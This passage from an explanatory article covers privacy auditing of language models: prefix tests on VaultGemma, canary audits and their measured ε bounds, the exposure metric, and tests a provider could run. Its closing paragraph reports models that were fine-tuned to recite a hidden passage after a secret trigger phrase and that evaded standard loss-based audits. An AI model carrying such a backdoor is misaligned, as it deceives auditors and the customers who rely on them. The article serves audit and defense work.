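Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but has twice as many weights. In the fine-tuning experiments on Qwen models, each doubling of size multiplied memorization by roughly 1.3 to 1.8. Memorization here differs by a factor of 1.4, so size alone could explain the gap. Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma, but Meta trained it on different data, which may contain more or fewer copies of these passages.

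VaultGemma is also a weaker language model, so it will fail on some passages that a better model could complete from general knowledge. The study had no control group of similar passages that none of the models had seen, which would show how often each model completes text it never trained on. It is unknown whether VaultGemma trained on the Pile, though much of the Pile's text is available elsewhere on the web.

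The benchmark favors passages that a model is known to be able to produce, so the 7.6% doesn't estimate how much of its training data VaultGemma memorized either. I think private training probably reduced copying of repeated text somewhat, but these figures can't show by how much.

### Measuring ε with canaries

A prefix test measures copying, but it can't check whether a training program really delivers the ε that its developers claim. Privacy auditing can, within limits. An auditor trains some models with a canary in the data and some without it, then tries to tell from each finished model whether the canary was there. Suppose the test flags a share T of the models trained with the canary and, wrongly, a share F of the others. Differential privacy requires T ≤ e^ε · F + δ, so

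ε ≥ ln((T − δ)/F).

The proof gives an upper limit on ε, and the audit gives a lower limit. If the lower limit exceeds the claimed ε, the claim is false. Otherwise, the claim may still be false, because a better test or a more unusual canary might raise the lower limit.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited an image-classifier training program with a claimed ε of 0.21. They added one mislabeled picture to a standard set of handwritten digits and trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without it. Their test for whether a model had been trained on the picture wrongly flagged 174 of the models trained without it. At the claimed ε, it should have flagged at most about 216 of the models trained with it, but it flagged 4,922. After a generous allowance for chance, this puts ε above 2.79.

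The developers had made the common mistake of dividing by the batch size twice when calculating the necessary noise, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. With the correct amount, the classifier was much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that training 1,000 models, which would take about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim.

*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes an even worse error, a program that averages the gradients before clipping them instead of clipping each one first. The claimed ε was 1.27, but the audit showed that the true ε was above 35. A less precise statistical analysis could only show a lower bound on ε below 10, which might have suggested that some privacy remained.

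Training thousands of large language models is impractical, so newer methods insert many canaries into a single training run, but these methods can miss serious faults. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) tests a program that divides each gradient by the batch size before clipping, which makes the noise far too small. An earlier single-run method detected the fault only when the claimed ε was small, while the newer one detected it in every setting.

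Auditors can also inspect the code directly. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) run a program on two datasets that differ in one record, using identical random numbers, and record the intermediate results. If a step that should not depend on the data gives different results, the program is leaking private information that the noise does not protect. The method also checks whether one record can change a quantity by more than the assumed limit. They audited 12 open-source libraries, including the private training library Opacus, and found 13 violations. This takes much less computation than auditing finished models, and it shows where the error is.

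The software behind VaultGemma includes tools for inserting canaries and computing audit results at each training step, as Balle and McKenna describe. But Google's report on VaultGemma includes only the prefix test results, so there is no published lower limit on its ε.

### What very weak noise does

Canaries for language models go back to Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*. In one experiment, they inserted a sentence of the form "The random number is 281265017" into a small collection of news text, trained a network on it, and ranked all billion possible numbers by how likely the network found them. Their measure, called exposure, is

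log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank of the true number).

A number ranked first out of a billion has an exposure of about 30, and a typical number that was not in the data has an exposure of about 1. Extraction succeeded whenever the estimated exposure was above 33, and never when it was below 31.

After ordinary training, the exposure was 31 and extraction worked. They then trained with DP-SGD at several noise levels:

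| Training | ε | Loss on test text | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Private | 1 billion | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Private | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| Private | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Private | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

Exposure fell to 2.8 even with an ε of a billion, which guarantees nothing. At that exposure, the true number ranks only in about the top seventh of the possibilities. Measured leakage can be far below the proven limit because the limit covers the worst case. Weight decay and dropout, which developers use to keep models from fitting their training data too closely, did not prevent extraction.

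This appeals to developers because the weakest noise reduced accuracy much less than a meaningful guarantee did. But the result was measured with one canary on a network with about 600,000 weights, and it may not extend to repeated text. In the experiment with invented facts described earlier, GPT-2 still learned facts at an ε of 1,311 if they were repeated often enough.

Later audits used better canaries. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, argued that the basic canaries of earlier work led to weak audits, and developed more effective ones for fine-tuned models. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model write fictional office emails with its randomness turned up, so that the text was odd but still readable. They added these to a collection of real company emails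 and fine-tuned Gemma 3 on the combined set.

In their private runs, the noise was only 0.4% of the clipping limit, far too little for a useful guarantee. It still greatly reduced how well a test could tell inserted canaries from omitted ones. They called leakage concerning if a test could identify 75% of the inserted canaries while wrongly flagging 25% of the omitted ones. Only the new canaries exceeded that threshold. An auditor using the older types (random strings, templates filled with invented personal details, and real emails) would have concluded that the noise was sufficient.

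This result concerns detecting whether a text was in the data, not reproducing it, so it does not contradict the 2018 result. But it shows that "no measurable leakage" depends on the canary. Mitchell and colleagues also found that the best canary changes with the training method. When they trained only a small number of added weights, the model memorized ordinary-looking text most easily, but when they trained all the weights, it memorized even random strings. The most readable canaries were best for testing extraction, and stranger ones were best for testing detection.

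The same team generated 100,000 emails with a fine-tuned model and trained a second model on them. They could still detect the original canaries and partly reconstruct them, although releasing only the generated emails was considerably safer than releasing the fine-tuned model.

### Auditing a model that already exists

Canaries have to go in before training. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, avoid this by using random strings that are already in the data, such as file hashes and shortened web addresses. Anyone can generate more strings in the same format. The auditor mixes each real string with c − 1 invented ones and has the model rank them. If training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, the real string comes first with a probability of at most

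e^ε/(c − 1 + e^ε).

Here ε is defined for swapping one string for another, so the ε in VaultGemma's guarantee becomes about 4 instead of 2. With 32 candidates, the real string should then rank first at most about 64% of the time, compared with 3% by guessing.

The number of strings and the number of candidates per string limit how large an ε such an audit can establish. Rossi and colleagues tested small Pythia models fine-tuned with DP-SGD on 197 real strings. An attack that picked the right string all 197 times would show that ε is at least 4.2 if it chose between two candidates each time, or at least 7.6 if it chose among 32 (ignoring δ).

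Google could run this audit on VaultGemma with strings that occur in only one training sequence. Outsiders can't, because the data is not public, but they could test whether VaultGemma's data mixture overlaps with the Pile, which is one question about the Illinois study. Rossi and colleagues used 100 real strings from a dataset to determine whether a model had trained on it, and they were correct in every case they tried. Outsiders could run the same test with strings from the Pile on Gemma 2 2B, which has VaultGemma's data mixture without the private training.

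### What a provider should test

A provider that wants to claim that its model does not regurgitate has an advantage over outside researchers, since it can search its own training data. These tests would give the claim some substance:

1. **Check the code.** Before the main run, compare the program's internal steps on paired datasets and audit a small model with canaries. A measured ε above the claimed one means that the guarantee is wrong.
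2. **Insert canaries into the real run.** Use several kinds, with between one and a few hundred copies each, and keep a matching set out of the data. This shows roughly how many copies it takes before extraction begins. Google did this for Smart Compose, a feature that suggests text in emails. Carlini and colleagues report that even 10,000 copies of a canary raised its exposure only to 10, too low for extraction.
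3. **Run the prefix test by number of copies.** Sample at least 1,000 passages from each range, counting near-copies, and publish the rate for each range beside the proven limit. No completions in 1,000 passages means a rate below about 0.3%.
4. **Use controls.** Give the model similar passages written after its data was collected, and give the same prompts to an ordinary model of equal size trained on the same data.
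5. **Try harder attacks.** Calculate the probability of each ending instead of relying on one greedy attempt, use longer prompts, and test famous works in full. Then fine-tune the model on other text and repeat the tests, because fine-tuning has brought back text that a chatbot had stopped producing.
6. **Search ordinary output.** Generate a large number of replies to everyday requests and look for runs of 50 or more tokens that also occur in the training data. This measures copying that nobody asked for.

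If a reply contains a phone number or address, the provider can also look it up in the training data, which would have resolved the two matches that the Illinois team could not confirm.

Customers would still have to trust the provider's account of its training. Che and colleagues fine-tuned billion-weight models to recite a hidden passage after a secret trigger phrase, and standard audits based on the models' loss found nothing wrong. Building such a model requires control of the training run, so the risk comes more from dishonest providers than from careless ones.
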